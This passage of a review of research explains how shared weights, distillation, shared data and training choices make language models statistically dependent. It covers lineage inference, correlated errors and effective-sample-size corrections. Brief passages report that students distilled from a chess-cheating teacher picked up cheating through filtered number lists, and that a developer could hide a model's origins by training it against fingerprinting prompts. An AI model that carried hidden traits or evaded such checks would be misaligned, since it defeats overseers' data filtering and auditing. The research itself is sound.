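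A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change Δ to those weights. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

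$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad \Delta^\top\delta = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the step size. The second expression is never negative, so the step cannot take the student away from the teacher's change, and it normally takes the student towards it. This holds even if the outputs are only numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

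Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the preference does not transfer between them.

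The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers scored 26.6%. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model.

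But removing the system prompt can eliminate most of the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When the test used the same system prompt as the training, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. Without a system prompt, only 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% for the original model.

Researchers disagree about whether a common starting point is necessary for transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models and found some transfer in every condition. The table shows their results for number lists. A run counts as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

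| What the teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

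The teacher and student do not need to share a starting point, but in these experiments transfer was far stronger when they did. With soft labels, using the same model for both had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of the student's weights, while Nief and colleagues found that doing so removed the effect. The difference may be due to the models, since most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used one with only 160 million parameters.

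Filtering training data does not guarantee that the models in a study are independent. A student model trained on a teacher's text can acquire one of the teacher's behaviours even if the developer removes every mention of that behaviour from the text. The risk appears greatest when the two have the same base model.

### Common web text, training sets and benchmarks

Models that share no weights may still have learned from much of the same text, often taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Yax and colleagues note that the developers of OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW each trained on their own version of this archive. When the researchers grouped models by their outputs, these three were close together, although they came from different organisations.

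Shared training text matters most when only part of the target population learned from it. If every model in the population trained on Common Crawl, the influence of Common Crawl is part of the population average. But if only half did, and a study tests only that half, the study's average effect may be wrong for the rest.

Developers also reuse data after pretraining. An early example is Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, so anyone who trains on them is also distilling that model. Reused data can also link models from different families. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), researchers fine-tuned descendants of two Llama models and one Qwen model on the same tasks, including grade-school maths and news summaries. A Qwen descendant and a Llama descendant could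 therefore have the same fine-tuning data but different base models. Developers can also adopt the same training methods, which may make their models behave similarly even when the data differ.

Benchmarks can make models alike without passing anything from one model to another. Developers often train several candidates and release the one that scores best on them. Evolutionary merging, the method in *MERGE³*, automates this selection. A program creates many merged models, keeps those that score best on a test, and merges them again.

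Suppose several developers release only models that score above 80% on the same maths test. If the models are otherwise unrelated, they can still be independent draws, but from a narrower population of models that pass the test. Similar results among them would not show that weaker models respond the same way. If the developers all switch to a different test, the whole population may change at once.

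### Recovering a lineage that nobody disclosed

Public records often leave out a model's origins. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a documented parent model, so researchers try to infer parentage from the models themselves.

If the weights are public, researchers can compare them directly. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for determining which of two related models came first, using other models in the family as reference points ("witnesses"). When the researchers merged two descendants of the same base model, the method with one witness correctly placed the merge after the base model about 96% to 97% of the time. It did not identify the two merged models.

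*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tests its method on five small families of seven or nine models each. The researchers made these families themselves, so they knew the true lineages, but each model had only one parent. Real families can be much larger and include merged models, which have more than one parent.

Outsiders can see only a closed model's outputs, so they must use those to estimate how closely it is related to other models. PhyloLM and LLM DNA both do this.

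### PhyloLM

Yax and colleagues based PhyloLM on a method from population genetics. Biologists compare populations by how common each gene variant, or allele, is in each one. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a piece of text to continue as a gene, and the next token as an allele.

The researchers took lines from recent maths and programming data and cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters. They found that 128 of these contexts, with 32 samples of the next token for each, gave a good balance between accuracy and cost. If $P_1(a|g)$ is the share of samples in which model 1 continues context *g* with token *a*, the similarity between two models is

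$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a|g)^2\right)}}$$

and the distance is $D = -\ln S$. Suppose there is just one context. One model continues it with "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time, and another chooses each word half the time. Their similarity is 0.89 and their distance is 0.11. (These numbers are invented.) Two models that never choose the same token have a similarity of zero and an infinite distance.

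A method called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree. For *n* models, it calculates

$$Q(i,j) = (n-2)D_{ij} - \sum_k D_{ik} - \sum_k D_{jk}$$

for every pair, joins the pair with the lowest value at a new branching point, and repeats the process with that point in place of the pair. Subtracting the sums prevents two models from being paired just because they are both fairly close to everything else.

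Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on five Mistral descendants whose developers had disclosed their origins. It recovered the correct tree with maths contexts, but with programming contexts it got only the branches right and put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it largely grouped families correctly.

Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict benchmark scores for a model family they had left out of the analysis. The predictions explained about 48% of the variation in scores between models.

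PhyloLM has several weaknesses. Neighbour joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its own descendants instead of above them. Chat services add hidden text to prompts, so two models may not be continuing the same context. PhyloLM could avoid this problem for only 14 of the 45 closed models. When two models divide words into tokens differently, it compares only the first four characters of their continuations. It also places OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW close together, which shows that similar training text can look like common descent.

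### LLM DNA

Wu and colleagues compare whole answers instead of single tokens. They define a model's "DNA" as a short list of numbers, $\tau_f$, that approximately preserves the differences between models' behaviour. For any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, it must satisfy

$$c_1 d_H(f_1,f_2) \le \lVert\tau_{f_1}-\tau_{f_2}\rVert \le c_2 d_H(f_1,f_2)$$

where $d_H$ measures how much the models' outputs differ across all possible inputs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Models that behave similarly must therefore have similar DNA, and the reverse.

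Nobody can test every possible input, so the researchers used 600 prompts from six benchmarks. As in the data kernel perspective space, an embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers. They concatenated each model's 600 lists and used a random projection to shorten the result to 128 numbers. They then used neighbour joining to build a tree of models from the distances between these shorter lists.

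The researchers calculated the DNA of 305 models from 153 organisations. To test whether DNA can show which models are related, they took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 74% for a version based on PhyloLM. Each test set had only about 33 pairs, so these percentages are rough. Accuracy fell to between 83% and 87% among models with the same tokenizer, which are harder to tell apart.

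Treating two models as related whenever the same organisation released both identified only 33% of the documented pairs of related models, because many people fine-tune models that someone else made.

Wu and colleagues argue that many of the classifier's apparent mistakes reflect real relationships missing from the records. That is plausible for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which come from the same developer. It is less convincing for some of their other examples, such as Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different developers. Similar answers alone do not show that one model descends from the other.

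Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the DNA intact. The DNA of Llama 3 8B Instruct moved by 0.69 when the researchers fine-tuned it on 10 maths problems and by 0.80 when they used 10,000. Some of the first change could be due to chance, since the models' outputs were partly random. Wu and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the test prompts could hide a copy's origins by training it to answer them differently.

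### Why lineage is a network

In a tree, each model has at most one parent, but a merged model has two or more, and a distilled model can have one parent that supplied its weights and another that supplied its training text. Neighbour joining produces a tree from any table of distances, so its output is not evidence that the models' history was a tree.

Wu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models lie near the Qwen3 models, which fits their Qwen weights. The finding doesn't show how the distilled models relate to R1, because the study only covered models with up to 70 billion parameters and R1 is much larger.

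Merging causes a problem that no choice of tree can solve. Suppose models C and D are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and E is an equal merge of C and D. To keep the example simple, suppose an instruction's effect in E is the average of its effects in C and D. The base model contributes a variance of 80 to each effect, and each round of fine-tuning adds an independent variance of 40. (These numbers are invented.) The covariances are then

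$$\operatorname{Cov}(C,D) = 80, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(C,E) = \operatorname{Cov}(D,E) = 80 + \tfrac{40}{2} = 100$$

If covariance came only from common ancestry in a tree, the two smallest of these three numbers would have to be equal, but they are 80 and 100. A tree that places E next to C would give D and E a covariance of 80, which understates how closely they are related.

Biologists have the same difficulty when species interbreed or genes pass between them. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) explains that a branching tree cannot fully represent these processes, so biologists use networks in which a species can have more than one line of descent. Such networks are harder to estimate than trees, partly because different histories can produce the same data. For language models, researchers can use a developer's record of the weights, teachers and training data behind each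 release to settle questions that they cannot answer from outputs alone.

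## How similar are existing models when similarity is measured?

Records of shared weights, teachers and training data can show that two models are related, but not how similarly they behave. Researchers have measured this similarity in two ways. Some check item by item whether models make the same mistakes. Others give each model a single value, such as how much an instruction raises its accuracy, and check whether those values are close.

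The two can come apart completely. Suppose models A and B both miss the same 40 questions out of 100, and the instruction "check your answer" corrects 20 of those mistakes in A but none in B. Their errors were identical, but the effects are 20 points and zero. Now suppose model C misses the first 40 questions, model D misses the last 40, and the instruction corrects ten mistakes in each. C and D share no errors, but the effect is 10 points in both. (These numbers are invented.)

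Only the similarity of effects directly determines how far an average effect generalises across models. A question that two models both miss lowers their scores with and without the instruction, so it largely cancels out when the effects are calculated. Shared errors matter more when combining the votes of several models, such as in a panel of model judges.

If all models in the population respond alike, τ (the between-model standard deviation) is small and a few models are enough. But when only related models respond alike, the intraclass correlation ρ is high, and each additional related model adds little information.

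### Shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Their main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which used 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

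Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. The table shows their results for shared errors, in percentage points. The last row is the sum of their three coefficients for accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point: average accuracy, nothing else shared | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
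| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Models of similar size also agreed more often. Whether developer or accuracy matters more depends on the leaderboard. On HELM, two accurate models from different developers would typically share more errors than two average models from the same developer.

Some pairs of models agreed far more than public information about them would suggest. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

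Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of shared errors that corrects for this. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options:

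$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where *D* is the set of questions and *o* runs over the options for question *x*. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

Here $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $|O(x)|$ is the number of options. CAPA is zero when two models agree as often as independent models would, positive when they agree more, and negative when they agree less.

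Suppose both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree 41.3% of the time (0.36 + 0.16/3). If the observed agreement is 60%, CAPA is 0.32.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, so more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Shared errors can therefore distort a measured effect if one model scores another's answers.

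Both measures assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, but one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If 70% of wrong answers went to one option and 15% to each of the other two, unrelated models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option 53.5% of the time, not 33%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that accurate models may prefer them. Part of the agreement they measured, and part of its rise with accuracy, may therefore come from the questions rather than from any relationship between the models.

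#### Errors in forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlate. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The error is the estimated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, but the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro excluded the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

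Spiro concludes that the three models function as a single oracle with noise. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters know nothing about the events or about each other. Each gives probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors still have a correlation of

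$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast})} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.86$$

which is higher than for any pair that Spiro tested. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same definition of error.

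In the same data, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. These values are fairly close, but three models are too few to show how this trait varies in a population.

#### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Many requests have no correct answer, so researchers can only compare what the models write. They do this prompt by prompt, as they do when measuring shared errors, but the comparison measures neither shared errors nor similar effects.

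In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each and compared the answers using an embedding model. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

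Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts are the wrong baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the main threshold in their analysis. The same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected matching human answers, so it is unclear whether people would write more varied ones.

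Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. The models heavily favour one idea, but this doesn't show whether an instruction to be original would change every model's answers by the same amount.

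#### From similar writing to shared errors

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They compared texts with a file-compression program. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

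$$\operatorname{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Two texts with many patterns in common compress well together. For example, texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.42. To remove similarity that comes only from using the same characters, Tieman and Markou also compared shuffled versions of the texts and subtracted the part of the distance predictable from that comparison. They interpret the remainder as a sign of differences in the processes that produced the texts, which they call generative-process diversity.

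They calculated these distances for 38 models from answers to open-ended prompts, then measured shared errors on ten separate benchmarks. For each pair of models, their correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong answers by using the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a given question coincide.

Models that wrote less alike shared fewer errors. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared errors beyond chance fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, so even the least alike pairs shared more errors than their accuracy and tempting wrong answers would explain.

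The 95% interval for the average correlation runs from −0.309 to −0.122, but it is calculated using the ten benchmarks as the sample. The same 38 models were tested on all ten, so the interval does not account for how the result could vary with a different set of models. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models instead, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks.

### Why pairs of models are not independent observations

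The 38 models form 703 pairs, and Kim and colleagues' 349 models form 60,726. These large numbers can make estimates look more precise than they are, because every model appears in many pairs. A model with unusual errors will have low similarity to all the others.

A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let the similarity of models *i* and *j* be

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is how similar model *i* tends to be to other models and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. With *n* models, the variance of the average over all pairs is

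$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

The first term shrinks with the number of models, not the number of pairs. Suppose there are 20 models, and half of the variance between pairs comes from the models and half from the pairs themselves. The true variance of the average is then ten times what it would be for 190 independent observations, so the 190 pairs are worth only 19. (The equal split is invented.)

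In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned 20 variants of Qwen2.5-7B, varying the training data, the number of training steps, the random seed and the size of the add-on set of weights. They tested all the variants on the same 15,361 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. To measure how much these very closely related models shared errors, they correlated each pair's results, with every answer marked right or wrong. Across the 190 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.847 to 0.939.

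Yang and Chen wanted to know which training settings made two variants more alike. Each variant appears in 19 pairs, so they did not report ordinary standard errors. They used a permutation test instead, which works roughly as follows:

1. Run a regression of the 190 correlations on the differences in training settings.
2. Randomly reassign the training settings among the 20 variants, keeping the table of correlations intact.
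3. Run the regression again, and repeat the process 2,000 times.
4. Count how often the reassigned settings give a coefficient at least as large as the real one.

All 19 pairs that include a variant change together, so the reassigned data keep the dependence between pairs. Yang and Chen used a refined version that first removes the influence of the other settings. They also calculated intervals by resampling the questions.

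| Relation between two variants | Change in correlation | 95% interval from resampling questions | Permutation *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same training data | +0.010 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| Different size of add-on weights | −0.022 | −0.024 to −0.020 | 0.0005 |
| Different random seed only | −0.011 | −0.013 to −0.009 | 0.029 |
| 1,500 steps' difference in training | +0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.573 |

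The two methods give different results for the number of training steps. The interval excludes zero because it holds the 20 variants fixed and accounts only for variation in the choice of questions. The permutation test shows that an association this large would often arise even if the settings had nothing to do with which variants were alike. A researcher who relied on the interval could mistake a peculiarity of these 20 variants for a general effect of longer training. The result for the random seed is also doubtful, since it is not significant after correcting for the four settings tested.

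Even the correlation between two particular models' errors depends on the score and the population of questions, so a researcher has to specify both. Among five variants of a smaller Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a median correlation of about 0.9 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for a score that gave MMLU and GSM8K equal weight. GSM8K has less than a tenth of the questions, so its average is noisier, and it accounted for 91% of the random variation in the equal-weight score. The variants also agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of separate questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

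### Similar traits and effects

Fewer studies report how a trait or treatment effect varies between related and unrelated models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports this for 15 models from six families. Each model played 100 characters and, as each character, answered 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

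Moral robustness is a trait, namely how consistently a model answers when it plays the same character repeatedly. It equals the reciprocal of the average standard deviation between repeats. Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation between characters, averaged over the questions. It is close to a treatment effect because it measures how much the model's answers change with the character.

Costa and colleagues found that the most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 33 times as high on robustness as the least robust models. Model family explained 96.3% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness. They ran the models at a low randomness setting, where the gaps between models are widest, so the factor of 33 may not apply at other settings.

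Susceptibility varied much less: its standard deviation was only 13% of its average. If the 15 models were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next model would extend about 29% on either side of the average. A study of a few models could therefore estimate typical susceptibility quite well, but its estimate of typical robustness would depend mainly on which families the study included.

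Family explained 53.9% of the variance in susceptibility (*p* = 0.137), which Costa and colleagues describe as no clear family dependence. Six families would explain about 36% of the variance among 15 models by chance alone, so 53.9% is weaker evidence of a family effect than it appears, but the result does not show that family has no influence. The published figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.95 for log robustness and 0.3 for susceptibility. The rough 95% interval for susceptibility runs from zero to about 0.85, so the data are compatible with both unrelated and very similar values within families.

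Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. But model families also differ in pretraining, so a comparison between families cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

#### Different post-training on the same base model

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's own instruction-tuned version, two Tülu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill. One model replied to a forum post, and a second model replied to the first. Each of the 16 combinations used the same 100,000 posts. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the second reply hedged, meaning it softened a claim with words from a fixed list.

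The choice of conversation partner acts as a treatment, and its effect can be calculated separately for each model. The table shows how often each model hedged after a reply from Meta's version and after one from R1-Distill.

| Model giving the second reply | After Meta's version | After R1-Distill | Effect in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's version | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Tülu 3 (DPO) | 28% | 20% | −8 |
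| Tülu 3 (RLVR) | 29% | 22% | −7 |
| R1-Distill | 20% | 34% | +14 |

The average effect is close to zero, but its standard deviation across models is about 10 points. With 100,000 posts per combination, random sampling of posts explains almost none of this variation. Four models from the same base therefore responded to the same treatment in opposite directions. The two Tülu models, which share much of their post-training, responded almost identically.

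Zhang and colleagues found the largest hedging gap, 18.2 points, between R1-Distill's replies to its own text and its replies to a Tülu model. This was larger than any hedging gap in their controlled comparison of four models from different families.

The title's claim that post-training matters more than family depends mostly on one unusual model, R1-Distill. The word list also agreed only moderately with a model that labelled the same replies (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), whereas kappa was 0.70 in the comparison between families. Post-training changed hedging in first replies, which is a trait and not an effect, by up to 76.5 points when Zhang and colleagues scored whole replies but only 19.5 when they scored the final paragraph. Differences between families reached 23.4 points.

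The two studies also use the word "family" differently. Costa and colleagues group models by developer, while the four Llama-based models come from three developers. Sharing a base model did not guarantee similar effects. Both sets of results are compatible with models resembling each other when the same developer post-trains them in the same way.

### How widely models can differ

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from seven developers score 1,946 transcripts on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The transcripts were of calls between large US companies and financial analysts. All the models received the same definitions, scales and instructions.

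The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. The lowest, 0.23, was for a measure with an explicit rule, the number of specific words such as names and dates divided by the length of the text. Like measures of shared errors, these correlations compare models item by item, but the items have no correct answers.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also divided the variance in scores into three parts. On average, 34.4% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from trait differences, meaning that some models gave higher scores than others overall. The remaining 32.2% came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. *Machine individuality* (2026) found a similar level of agreement in models' ratings of words, where it accounted for 32.1% of the variance.

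Averaging several models helps more with rankings than with the scores themselves. If $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_{pt}^2$ are the three parts of the variance, the reliability of an average over *k* models is

$$R_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2/k}, \qquad R_{\text{level}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + (\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2)/k}$$

With the average figures above, one model has a reliability of 0.52 for ranking transcripts and 0.34 for giving them the right level. Averaging seven models raises these to 0.88 and 0.79. The seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for levels on only five. The reliability formulas treat the seven models as independent draws from a population of models.

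The differences also changed the conclusions of a financial analysis. Boustanifar and Mansouri estimated how each measure relates to stock returns around the calls, using one model's scores at a time. Each model gives its own estimate, so the estimated relationship plays the same role as a treatment effect. For sentiment and uncertainty, all seven models gave the same sign, but the size of the relationship differed by up to 60%. For some other measures, the sign and statistical significance also depended on the model. Newer, more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

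## How much does dependence reduce the effective number of models?

Testing more models makes the estimate of an average effect more precise, but a model that resembles one already tested adds less precision than an unrelated model would. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give the same precision as the dependent ones tested, so twelve related models may have an effective number of only five.

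### Families of equal size

Suppose a study tests *n* models in families of *m*. The true effects all have variance τ², two effects in the same family have correlation ρ, and effects in different families are independent. The variance of the average effect is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, and each model has a covariance of ρτ² with each of its *m* − 1 relatives, so

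$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \frac{n\tau^2 + n(m-1)\rho\tau^2}{n^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

For independent models, the variance would be τ²/*n*. The term in brackets is therefore the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance. Dividing the number of models by it gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families (ρ = 0), the effective number of models equals the actual number. If models in the same family have identical effects (ρ = 1), it equals the number of families. Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as neighbourhoods. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same derivation for repeated right-or-wrong answers from a language model.

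Suppose the 12 invented models come from four families of three, with a correlation of 0.75 between true effects within a family. The average effect is still 10 points, τ is 12 and each model's sampling error is 5. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, so the effective number of models is 12/2.5 = 4.8.

The sampling errors remain independent because each model answered its own prompts. The design effect therefore applies only to the variation in true effects:

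$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{12^2 \times 2.5}{12} + \frac{5^2}{12}} = 5.66$$

When the models were unrelated, the standard error was 3.75. (Dividing 13 by √4.8 gives a slightly larger answer than 5.66, because it treats the sampling errors as correlated too.)

The multiplier also rises, from 2.20 to 3.18, because four independent families leave only 3 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is now about −8 to 28 points, so the researcher can no longer rule out that the instruction lowers accuracy on average. With the larger standard error but the old multiplier, the interval would have been −2.5 to 22.5.

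*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested both corrections in simulations of texts grouped by author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time with only the sample size corrected, and 94.7% with the degrees of freedom corrected as well. The degrees-of-freedom correction matters far more with four model families than with 20 authors.

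Researchers rarely know ρ well, so it helps to try several values. The table does this for the invented example.

| Relation between the 12 models | Effective number | Standard error, in points | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All unrelated | 12 | 3.75 | 1.7 to 18.3 |
| Four families, ρ = 0.25 | 8 | 4.48 | about −4 to 24 |
| Four families, ρ = 0.75 | 4.8 | 5.66 | about −8 to 28 |
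| Four families, ρ = 1 | 4 | 6.17 | about −10 to 30 |

Real traits cover most of this range. The results of Costa and colleagues' moral role-play study implied a ρ of about 0.3 for susceptibility and 0.95 for the logarithm of robustness. Twelve models in families of three would count as 7.5 models for the first trait and 4.1 for the second.

### The general formula

Anglin notes that when families differ in size, using the average size in the design effect is a reasonable approximation. It becomes inaccurate if one family dominates. Suppose nine of the 12 models belong to one family and the other three are unrelated to any other model. The average family size is still three, so the approximation gives an effective number of 4.8. Adding up the covariances instead gives a design effect of 5.5 and an effective number of 2.2, because the nine related models make up three quarters of the models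 being averaged.

The researcher can recover some of the lost precision by giving the nine relatives less weight. Let *R* be the correlation matrix, a table with the correlation between every pair of effects, and let *w* be a list of weights that add up to 1. The variance of the weighted average is $\tau^2 w^\top R w$. It is lowest when every model has the same covariance with the weighted average, since otherwise moving some weight from a model with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would reduce it. That condition gives

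$$w = \frac{R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{\mathbf{1}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The effective number under the best weights is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \mathbf{1}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

or the sum of all the entries in the inverse of *R*. Vallejos and Osorio, in *Effective Sample Size of Spatial Process Models*, use this definition for measurements taken at neighbouring places.

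The effective numbers of independent families add up. A family of *m* equally correlated models contributes *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), so each family of three in the invented example counts as 1.2 models, and the four families together count as 4.8. In the lopsided study, the family of nine counts as 1.3 models and the three unrelated models count as one each, for a total of 4.3 with the best weights. That is nearly double the 2.2 that a plain average would give.

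The gain from weighting is often smaller. *Designing Independent Variation* (Cadahia Delgado, 2026), a paper on price experiments, considers two units with a correlation of 0.9 and a third independent of both. The best weights reduce the variance by 8.7% compared with a plain average. Cadahia Delgado also warns that the "effective number" some researchers calculate from the eigenvalues of *R* can be different. One common version gives 5.6 instead of 4.8 for the four invented families, so a paper that reports an effective number should also report its formula.

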